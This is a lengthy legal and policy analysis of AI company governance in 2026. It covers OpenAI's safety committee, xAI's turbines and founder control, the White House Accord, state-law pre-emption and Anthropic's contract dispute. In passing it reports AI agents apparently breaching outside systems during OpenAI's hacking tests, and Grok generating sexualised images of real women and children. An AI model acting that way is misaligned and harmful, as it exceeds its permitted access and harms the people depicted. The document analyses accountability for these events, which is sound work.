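The safety committee has authority over how models are developed as well as released, and this includes the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation of the breach. There is no public information about whether the committee did anything beforehand. It may never have heard about the warning signs, since OpenAI's own managers did not connect them. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help oversee the company. If the foundation has no such staff, the committee's part-time directors depend on the company to tell them when something is wrong.

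The breach also does not show that the directors broke the rule on safety decisions. That rule binds the company's board and the committee, but it was on-call staff who advised on 27 June that the test could continue. If the directors never considered the test, they could not have put profit first. The more plausible criticism is that the board failed to make sure such decisions reached it, which is a question of ordinary care.

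Not For Private Gain reviewed the twenty commitments in September 2026. It judged OpenAI compliant with five and presumed compliance with eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It called three potentially breached: the rule on safety decisions, the resources for the foundation and the independence of the company's board. The remaining four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The reviewers oppose the deal, but their count mainly shows how little an outsider can verify. For example, the contract that gives the committee its approval right goes to the attorney general, not the public.

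The committee's power to go beyond OpenAI's own thresholds became more valuable in May 2026, when OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Anthropic had similarly written a second document for California. Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's new framework a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework and notes that it mostly leaves out models used only inside the company. The committee can still demand more for those models, whichever document the law makes binding.

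Neither state is publicly known to have invoked the agreement over the breaches. Delaware's Department of Justice served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*), but the subpoena's legal basis is not established. The California Attorney General's Office did not mention the agreement when it announced its own subpoena, and its November lawsuit relies on consumer-protection and nuisance law. Bonta blamed the attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to The Vanguard USA. A year earlier he had said his agreement would ensure the opposite. He may have preferred the older laws because they carry penalties and do not require him to prove what directors were thinking. The agreement expressly leaves him free to bring other cases.

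Two of the agreement's terms would be much easier to enforce than the rule on safety decisions. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to have a second director, in addition to Kolter, serving only on the foundation's board, and its first annual report was due at about the same time. In September it had neither. It is not established whether OpenAI met the deadlines, but a judge could use a list of names to decide whether it had the second director.

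## xAI and companies that one person controls

Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, in 2023. No internal body there could enforce a decision to halt a release he wanted, whereas OpenAI's safety committee can halt one that Sam Altman wants. xAI took over Musk's social network, X, in March 2025, and his rocket company, SpaceX, acquired them both on 2 February 2026. The AI business is now called SpaceXAI, though the name xAI is still widely used.

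### Musk's votes and offices

SpaceX sold shares to the public in mid-2026, and Fortune (2026) covered its first quarterly report as a listed company in August. The sale barely touched Musk's control, because SpaceX has super-voting shares. Each Class A share, the kind the public could buy, carries one vote, and each Class B share carries ten. The figures in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a preliminary prospectus, imply the following position after the sale:

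- Musk's shares: 6.07 billion of 13.08 billion, or 46.4%
- Musk's votes: 53.0 billion of 64.3 billion, or 82.4%
- Votes of the new public shares: 0.56 billion of 64.3 billion, or 0.9%

Musk is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. Under the charter, only a majority of the Class B votes can remove him as a director, chief executive or chairman, and he holds more than 90 per cent of the Class B shares. Fund overseers who objected to the plan wrote that "as a mathematical matter" he can be fired only if he votes against himself, according to Fortune (2026).

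SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk, which is unusual even among companies with super-voting shares. The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk told Wang and Binnie (2026), in *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows*, that boards usually keep the power to dismiss a chief executive, and that controlling shareholders rely on their power to replace the board. A board that can dismiss the founder can do so before the founder replaces it.

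Shareholders have little chance of stopping him in court either. The usual route is a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues the directors on the company's behalf. The Massey Energy case, about managers who thought they knew better than mining regulators, was one. SpaceX's bylaws allow these suits only by shareholders who together own 3 per cent of the company, a stake worth about $53 billion at the offering price. Among the other directors and executives, only Antonio Gracias has that much, through funds he runs. Texas law, which governs SpaceX, also presumes that directors acted in good faith and obeyed the law, and it requires a shareholder to prove a breach of duty involving fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law.

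CII (2026), a council of institutional investors, complained in June that buyers of the public shares would have "little or no voice". The prospectus had disclosed this risk, and investors were free not to buy. People who live near a data centre or appear in a faked photograph did not choose to be affected.

The listing did increase disclosure, because SpaceX now has to describe its legal proceedings to investors every quarter. MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026) reports that the first such filing recorded $354 million for losses that SpaceX considered probable across all its cases, not only those about AI. In Bovens's terms, shareholders receive the information but cannot impose consequences, although securities regulators can act if it is false.

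### Gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

The Clean Air Act generally requires a company to get one permit before it builds a large stationary source of air pollution and another to operate it. States issue most of these permits under plans approved by the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Mobile engines come under different rules. The distinction matters to xAI because it used gas turbines to make up the shortfall when the local grid could not supply enough electricity to its data centres soon enough.

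xAI began running turbines at its first Memphis site in 2024 without applying for a permit. It relied on an exemption that allowed this for 364 days, according to The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company*. By June 2025 the county health department was considering an application for 15 turbines, while the Southern Environmental Law Center counted as many as 35 on the site. That month the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, gave notice that it intended to sue xAI. The company later removed 20 turbines and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. No court is known to have decided whether the exemption covered the turbines.

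xAI then used a similar approach a few miles away in Southaven, Mississippi, to power its second data centre, Colossus 2. In July 2025 the state's environmental regulator told the company that it needed no air permits. The regulator regarded the turbines as "temporary" and "mobile" since they were to remain on flatbed trailers. On 14 April 2026 the NAACP sued. Its complaint counted at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of 495 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 400,000 American homes.

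The number of turbines had reached 69 by October, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). The state allows such turbines to run for 12 months. It gave some of them five more months because the permanent turbines, which do have permits, were late. The state maintains that xAI is complying with its rules.

The federal position is less clear. Environmental groups read an EPA rule of January 2026 as confirming that trailer-mounted turbines need permits. In June, the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side and have it dismissed. It called the data centre "a matter of paramount national security" and argued that permits were Mississippi's responsibility. On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown let the department join but refused to dismiss the suit. She wrote that Congress meant to let individuals sue even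 when governments "decline to enforce" the act.

On 30 October Judge Brown rejected xAI's own attempt to have the case dismissed, as The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* reports. The company had argued that the turbines were mobile, the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, and the constitution does not allow private citizens to enforce the act. Brown held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's federally approved plan. The ruling removes xAI's main defence but does not settle whether it broke the law. The plaintiffs must still prove their facts, including the emissions. They first estimated these at about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year and later at more than 5,000, probably because xAI had added turbines. Their request for an order to stop the turbines during the case was still pending at the end of October.

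xAI can fairly point out that the state regulator told it no permit was necessary. A company that follows a regulator's written advice is not ignoring the law, even if a judge later finds the advice wrong. But the advice depended on treating a large power station as temporary and mobile. Putting it on trailers resembles McBarnet's example of firms that paid bonuses in wine, since it may satisfy the words of a rule while defeating the purpose. The comparison is not perfect, because utilities also hire trailer-mounted turbines for emergencies, so the trailers need not have been a legal device.

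The timing counts more heavily against the company. By June 2025, xAI knew from its experience in Memphis that civil-rights lawyers disputed its use of such exemptions. It still installed the first Southaven turbines that August, and it more than doubled their number after the NAACP sued. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports that in August 2026 the company said it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger, permitted plant, which could take at least a year.

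Waiting for permits would have been expensive. SpaceX's prospectus boasts that xAI got the first part of Colossus 2 running in 91 days, compared with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100-megawatt site, and gives on-site power as one reason for its speed. A court can impose a penalty of up to about $124,000 a day for each violation of the Clean Air Act. Over a year, the maximum depends on what counts as a violation:

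- One violation for the whole site: 365 × $124,000 = about $45 million
- One for each of the first 27 turbines: 27 × $45 million = about $1.2 billion

SpaceX spent $7.7 billion on AI equipment and buildings in the first three months of 2026, or about $86 million a day. The lower penalty equals about half a day of that spending, and the higher one about two weeks. A company that considered only the penalties it expected would probably not have left its hardware idle for months to avoid either one. An order to switch off the turbines would be a much greater threat.

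### The sexual images made with Grok

On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. X users then asked the chatbot to undress real women and children in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. X restricted the feature on 8 January. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days (The Decoder, *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

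Musk said at the time that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok. His statement and the estimates may both be accurate, because an image can sexualise a child without showing the child naked.

Authorities in several countries opened investigations. These are the three that bear most directly on xAI's duties in its largest Western markets:

| Authority | Opened in 2026 | Main question | Outcome by early December |
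|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | 12 January | Did X assess the risk of illegal images before changing its service, keep them from users and remove them quickly? | Evidence gathered; no provisional finding announced |
| California's attorney general | 14 January | Did xAI break state laws on sexual images of children and non-consensual deepfakes? | Letter of 16 January ordering xAI to stop; no known ruling or penalty |
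| European Commission | 26 January | Did X assess and reduce the risks of Grok, and report on them before introducing it? | No known finding or fine |

X says that it removes illegal content, suspends the accounts responsible and cooperates with the authorities, and that anyone who uses Grok to make unlawful images will face consequences, according to Gamereactor's *Ofcom escalates Grok probe*. Blaming users is a reasonable defence for photographs that people upload, but it is weaker here because the company's own software made the images and the company could limit what the software can generate.

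City AM's *Ofcom investigation launched into Grok AI deepfakes on X* reported that Britain's rules were written for content that users post and are unclear about content that a platform's own software generates. Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) explains that AI images shared by users count as user content, which leaves some doubt about images that the Grok account posted itself. A chatbot can also fall outside the British act if its users cannot interact with each other, it does not search multiple websites and it cannot generate pornography. Grok searches the web, so this exemption probably does not apply to it.

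The Commission may have an easier case, because part of it concerns paperwork. The Digital Services Act required X to assess the risks of any new feature likely to have a critical effect on its service, and to send the Commission a report before introducing it. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) lists this duty among those under investigation. The Commission can establish whether such a report exists without deciding which of a million pictures were illegal.

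xAI's changes came in stages, usually after outsiders had found a problem. In January it announced technical limits on image generation, and Ofcom confirmed that X had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Reuters later found that Grok still produced sexualised pictures when users said that the subjects had not consented. In June, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes on Grok's own website, including some of an American politician, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). By October xAI had stopped British users of the separate Grok chatbot from viewing, generating or sharing pornography, as *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) reported. Safety filters do fail, and people work hard to get round them, so one failure would say little. Repeated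 failures over six months suggest that the company did not test its own fixes very thoroughly.

The company's dealings with investigators have been better than Musk's comments suggest. He accused the British government of looking for "any excuse for censorship", but X met the 9 January deadline that Ofcom had set four days earlier (Mann, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, 2026). Ofcom used formal powers to collect much of its evidence. It also found that some accounts could see pornography without proof of the user's age, which X then corrected. In France, Musk stayed away in April when prosecutors summoned him for questioning about X and Grok (The Star, *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market*, 2026). The prosecutors had earlier described the interview as voluntary, so his absence was discourteous but not necessarily unlawful.

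SpaceX warned investors that it could lose access to markets because of the investigations, and its prospectus put the legal risks linked to Grok at more than €460 million, according to Clubic. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue. Based on 2025 revenue, that is about $320 million for SpaceX's AI division, which includes X, and about $1.9 billion for SpaceX as a whole. The merger may therefore have raised the maximum fine almost sixfold, if regulators can count the parent company's revenue.

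No authority is known to have issued a fine over the images in the eleven months since they appeared. The Commission did fine X €120 million under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, for misleading verification badges and for failing to give researchers data and the public enough information about advertising. In July 2026 it approved X's plan for correcting violations of the act, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The plan suggests that X can change its conduct once a regulator has reached a decision.

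### Who can remove the chief executive elsewhere

Musk's position is an extreme version of a common arrangement. Suppose a founder owns only ten-vote shares and everyone else owns one-vote shares. If *s* is the founder's fraction of all the shares, the founder's fraction of the votes is

*v* = 10*s* ÷ (1 + 9*s*).

The founder has a majority of the votes once *s* exceeds one eleventh, or 9.1 per cent. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 per cent of Meta, which by this formula gives him 60 per cent of the votes. The figure in Meta's 2025 proxy statement, the document it sends to shareholders before their annual meeting, was about 61 per cent.

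| Company | Votes or appointment rights | Who can remove the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk: about 82% of the votes after the share sale | Class B shareholders, in practice Musk alone |
| Meta | Zuckerberg: about 61% of the votes in 2025 | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace |
| Alphabet (Google) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin: together just over half of the votes in 2025 | The board, which the two founders can replace if they agree |
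| Anthropic | A trust with the right, by design, to appoint most directors | The board |
| OpenAI | A foundation that appoints the directors | The company's board, which the foundation can change |
| Microsoft | No controlling shareholder | The board, which all shareholders elect |

Unlike Meta and SpaceX, Alphabet is not run by a founder. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has no controlling stake and can lose his job. No single person controls the company, because its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, each need the other's votes to do so.

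Anthropic tried to avoid founder control in two ways. The first was to be a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's business now is, with the stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This status lets directors put caution ahead of profit but does little to make them do so, because only shareholders can sue if directors neglect the purpose. A company can also give up the status. xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada but had stopped being one by May 2024, as CNBC reported more than a year later.

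The second is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic announced in 2023. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. Under the original plan, it would go from electing one director in five to electing a majority within about four years. Its early choices were Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

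The trust appoints directors but cannot give them orders, and they owe the same legal duties as the rest of the board. Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, the trust cannot itself block a model's release. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic defends this as a safeguard in case an experimental design goes wrong. It did not publish the required percentages when it announced the trust, so outsiders could not judge how secure the trustees were. The company sold shares to the public in November 2026, and it is not established whether the sale changed these terms.

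Anthropic's trust is not known to have opposed management in public. In February 2026, the company dropped its commitment to pause development, and its policy called for consulting the trust about changes. The trustees may have objected privately or found the case against unilateral pledges convincing.

### Does founder control weaken compliance?

Control by one person arguably makes a company less likely to obey the law. In an ordinary company, if the chief executive wants to break a costly rule, the company's lawyers can take the matter to the board, which can refuse or dismiss the chief executive. Directors have a personal reason to act, since courts can hold them liable for knowingly letting a company break the law. These checks are weaker when a founder can replace the directors or they cannot dismiss the founder. Whether the company obeys the law then depends heavily on the founder's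 attitude to it. If Musk regards a British safety rule as censorship, nobody at SpaceX can force him to obey it, though his lawyers can advise him to.

Ordinary boards are an imperfect check, however, because they answer to shareholders, who may profit from a breach. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2017) studied DuPont, a chemical company with no controlling founder that released a toxic chemical from a West Virginia plant for decades. They concluded that polluting had been the profitable choice at the time, given a reasonable estimate of the chance of getting caught. Giving shareholders more power would therefore not have helped the plant's neighbours.

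A founder also has more of his own money at risk than a hired manager. Musk, with 46 per cent of the shares, would bear about $460 million of a $1 billion fine on SpaceX, while Zuckerberg would bear about $130 million of the same fine on Meta. By Becker's reasoning, this should make Musk more careful than Zuckerberg, unless he is so rich that the loss wouldn't matter to him.

Research on American companies with two classes of shares supports part of this. *Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) found that a company's market value rose with insiders' share of the profits and fell with their share of the votes. *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) found that chief executives were paid more and made more acquisitions that harmed shareholders when the gap between insiders' voting power and their financial stake was wider. Both papers measure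 harm to investors, not whether companies obey the law.

However, the closest available evidence on compliance is a study in which family-controlled companies polluted less than others. Berrone and colleagues (2010), in *Socioemotional Wealth and Corporate Responses to Institutional Pressures*, compared 194 American companies that had to report their toxic emissions. They attribute the difference, which was larger when plants were close to headquarters, to families' concern for their local reputation. That motive may be weak for a founder with turbines in Southaven and headquarters in Texas. Pollution is also an imperfect measure of compliance, because companies can cut emissions that the law allows.

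Defenders of founder control argue that a founder with a majority of the votes can stop profitable work that seems dangerous, and investors cannot remove him for it. In 2023 OpenAI's directors found it hard to act against both staff and a major investor. A founder with a majority could still lose his staff, but investors could not outvote him. The same control lets him disobey the law on principle. In 2010 Google gave up most of its search business in mainland China because it would no longer censor results as Chinese law required. Sergey Brin, one of its founders, strongly supported the decision. Many people admired it, but it was a refusal to follow local law, and it was possible partly because Google's founders did not have to fear their shareholders.

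If this is right, founder-controlled companies should differ more from one another than other companies do, but they won't necessarily behave worse on average. The record so far is compatible with that. Google signed all of the EU's Code of Practice, xAI signed one chapter and Meta refused to sign. xAI also published the training-data summary that California requires while asking the courts to strike down the requirement.

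There are too few companies to tell whether control by a founder makes a company less likely to comply. Of the seven main American developers, the only two that did not sign the whole Code are among the three whose founders hold most of the votes. If two of the seven had declined at random, there would have been a one-in-seven chance that both came from those three. Signing was also optional, and the pattern disappears for legal duties. Meta and Anthropic both downloaded pirated books, and the largest known set of agent breaches happened at OpenAI. Of these companies, only Meta has a controlling founder.

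Other differences could explain xAI's conduct just as well. It is younger than its main rivals and was trying to catch up with them. It is connected to a social network, where a harmful image can reach millions of people within hours. It also had a state regulator's approval and the Justice Department's support in the turbine dispute, which might have encouraged any company to carry on.

Comparing one company before and after a founder-like owner took over avoids some of these problems. Twitter, as X was then called, had widely spread shareholders when it agreed in May 2022 to pay $150 million for using phone numbers that people had given for security to target advertising. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said this breached an order it had imposed on the company in 2011. Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. The FTC later reported that he had told staff to give outside journalists broad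 access to the company's systems, which might have exposed private data in breach of a new order. It said long-serving security employees had stepped in to limit the access. The company had broken the earlier order under an ordinary board, but Musk could dismiss the employees who prevented a possible breach of the new one.

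## Washington: a voluntary accord, attacks on state law, and the Anthropic dispute

Six companies promised on 29 September 2026 to let outside auditors check their AI safety controls. The promise is in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump signed with Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Greg Brockman for OpenAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.

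### What the companies promised

The Accord is one page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of it, including the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company agreed to set up:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
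- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

On paper, the auditor and the board committee go further than SB 53, which requires neither. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government appoints no common auditor and that there is no agreed method of testing. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, so the board is what Bovens calls the forum, the body to which the company must account. At SpaceX, xAI's parent, Musk has enough votes to replace the directors.

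No official can enforce the Accord. Congress did not pass it, it sets no penalty, and it is probably not a contract, because American courts generally require each side to give something in exchange and the government promised the companies nothing. Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In June he had already signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for government access to advanced models before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order asks companies for a month's access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft.

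The companies and the White House have since agreed on dates. On 3 December, 65 days after the signing, officials met all six companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January. No company is publicly known to have appointed an auditor under the Accord yet, which is understandable after two months because few people are qualified to do the work. Nobody monitored the White House pledges of 2023, and the new deadlines improve on them because outsiders can check whether a company has named an auditor.

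### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

The FTC enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices and has long treated broken privacy promises as deceptive. In 2012 Facebook accepted an FTC order to settle charges that it had broken such promises. Unlike the original promises, the order was backed by fines, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaching it.

The Accord could acquire force in the same way, though some of its wording is too loose. It would be hard to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", but a statement that an independent auditor has tested them is either true or false, and the FTC or a state attorney general could sue over a false one. Rob Bonta's case against OpenAI already relies on this theory. Investors could sue too, because securities law forbids materially misleading statements to shareholders, and every signatory except OpenAI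 is publicly traded or belongs to a company that is.

A government contract is the other main route. If a department copied the Accord's terms into a contract, it could cancel the contract or claim damages if the company broke them. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly hides a breach of an important term to get paid can owe three times the government's loss. No federal contract is publicly known to include the Accord's terms. In Anthropic's case, the Department of War used its buying power for the opposite purpose, to remove the company's restrictions on the use of its model.

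The signatories also accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Until Congress does so, the binding American rules written for frontier AI are state laws, and the administration has spent a year trying to remove or weaken state AI laws.

### The campaign against state law

Federal law can displace state law on the same matter, which lawyers call pre-emption. Congress came close to using this power in 2025, when a budget bill contained a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

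Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 telling the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), objected that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right about the basic rule, because pre-emption has to come from the Constitution, a statute or a regulation that Congress authorised. The task force therefore has to convince a judge that a state law conflicts with one of these.

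It does not appear to have won such a ruling by the end of November, but pressure from the administration has had results without one. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a law based on giving people notice, and EPIC complained that this removed "many important safety and testing requirements". In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a law much like SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader on 12 February that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, though the letter may not have been the only reason.

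On 1 July the FTC voted to seek comments on a proposed policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to pre-empt state law. A policy statement is normally an agency's opinion about the law, and a court need not follow it.

Only Congress can settle the matter, and its leading bill has changed direction. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which uses the same computing threshold as SB 53. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53's main duties fall within those areas, though the word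 "new" leaves room to argue that existing laws would survive.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would turn this ban into a "floor", meaning that federal law would override a state law only if the state law protected people less. The new version would also expand incident reporting, but its full text had not appeared by the end of November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

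| Attempt | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Removed by the Senate |
| Executive order of December 2025 | In force, but cannot itself cancel a state law |
| White House framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard", March 2026 | A proposal to Congress |
| FTC policy statement, July 2026 | Proposed, with no final version known |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Under revision |

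Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which makes outright removal of state laws less likely but does not guarantee a federal minimum standard. A federal law would still need Republican support, because Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to end debate, and at least 259 in the House, where overriding a veto takes 290 votes if every member votes.

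### One national standard?

The case for a single standard is strongest for the risks that SB 53 addresses. An AI-assisted cyberattack can cross state borders, and a developer cannot train a separate model for each state. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that even Fiefia, who opposes broad pre-emption, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. In the same debate, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argued that state rules can conflict. He cited online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it.

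CCIA also argues that pre-emption would save money. Its chief economist estimated that the federal government would save about $600 billion by 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this, or 94 per cent, is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on his assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption. The association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but states enacted only 131 of them.

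Removing a law like SB 53 would not help the small businesses Schruers worries about most, because it applies only to developers of very large models. These developers also seem able to manage more than one set of rules. OpenAI, for example, wrote one framework to comply with both SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice.

The main argument against removing state law before Congress passes a federal law is that nothing would replace it. Congress has debated AI legislation for years without passing a general safety law, and companies would have less reason to support one once they had got rid of the state rules. Fiefia objects even to a temporary freeze, because "Three years is a lifetime in AI". The Hugging Face breach supports his objection, since it exposed a gap in SB 53's reporting duty within seven months of the law taking effect. A three-year freeze starting that summer might have stopped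 California from closing the gap until 2029.

Butler's proposal that Congress match the strongest state protections would give companies consistency without a gap. Trahan's floor is similar, but someone would have to decide which law protects people more when one has a shorter reporting deadline and the other has a broader definition of an incident.

### Lobbying and election money

AI companies and their executives have funded both positions. Leading the Future, a political group that favours a single national framework, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's frontier AI law. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and opposes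 pre-empting state law without a strong federal standard.

The New York Times reported in the same month that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. Meta also spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent roughly $3 million each, according to the companies' lobbying disclosures. Meta's lobbying total covers every issue, including social media.

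This spending has not reliably gotten companies what they wanted. In May, CCIA, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it. Companies' positions have also shifted. In August, OpenAI, whose president funds the campaign for a national framework, asked California to strengthen SB 53. All this spending is lawful if companies make the required disclosures, but they have far more to spend than the people the rules protect.

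### Inquiries by the FTC and the Senate

An FTC official confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, so the breach cannot have prompted it.

The FTC can demand documents and testimony, and ask a federal court to compel a company that refuses. If it finds deception, it can sue or negotiate an order. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it can seek heavy penalties for breaching an order, as it did with Facebook. It has announced no finding or complaint from this inquiry.

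Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach in September. A Senate committee can subpoena records and witnesses, and lying to it is a crime. It cannot fine OpenAI or order it to change its tests, so its main power is to make the company explain itself in public. No findings are publicly known. Republicans lose control of the Senate's committees in January, but scrutiny will probably continue. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups have signalled that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

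### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic's worst conflict with the government was over a contract. In July 2025, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

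That autumn the department told Anthropic to accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses" of its model, Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out both sides' reasons. Amodei argued that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, called the concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department.

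On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable.

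Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Formal designations under two statutes followed in early March. Anthropic challenged them on 9 March in two courts, which reached opposite results:

| | Federal district court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
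|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did the government punish Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No, it acted on the refusal of a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes, prompt notice afterwards was enough |
| Outcome | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Exclusion from the department's systems and contract work upheld |

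The courts reached different conclusions partly because they applied different statutes. Under the Supply Chain Security Act, a risk exists if someone may "sabotage" a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. According to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the court's majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever the motive. Section 3252 requires an adversary, and Judge Rita Lin in California held that a supplier openly insisting on its contract terms is not one.

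The courts also disagreed about why the government acted, a question the statutes do not settle. Lin concluded from officials' conduct at the time that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. The officials' entire written justification was a four-page memorandum, which they produced after two of the three measures she was reviewing. They later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Immediately after the ban, they were still pursuing a contract and told Anthropic, "we are very close here".

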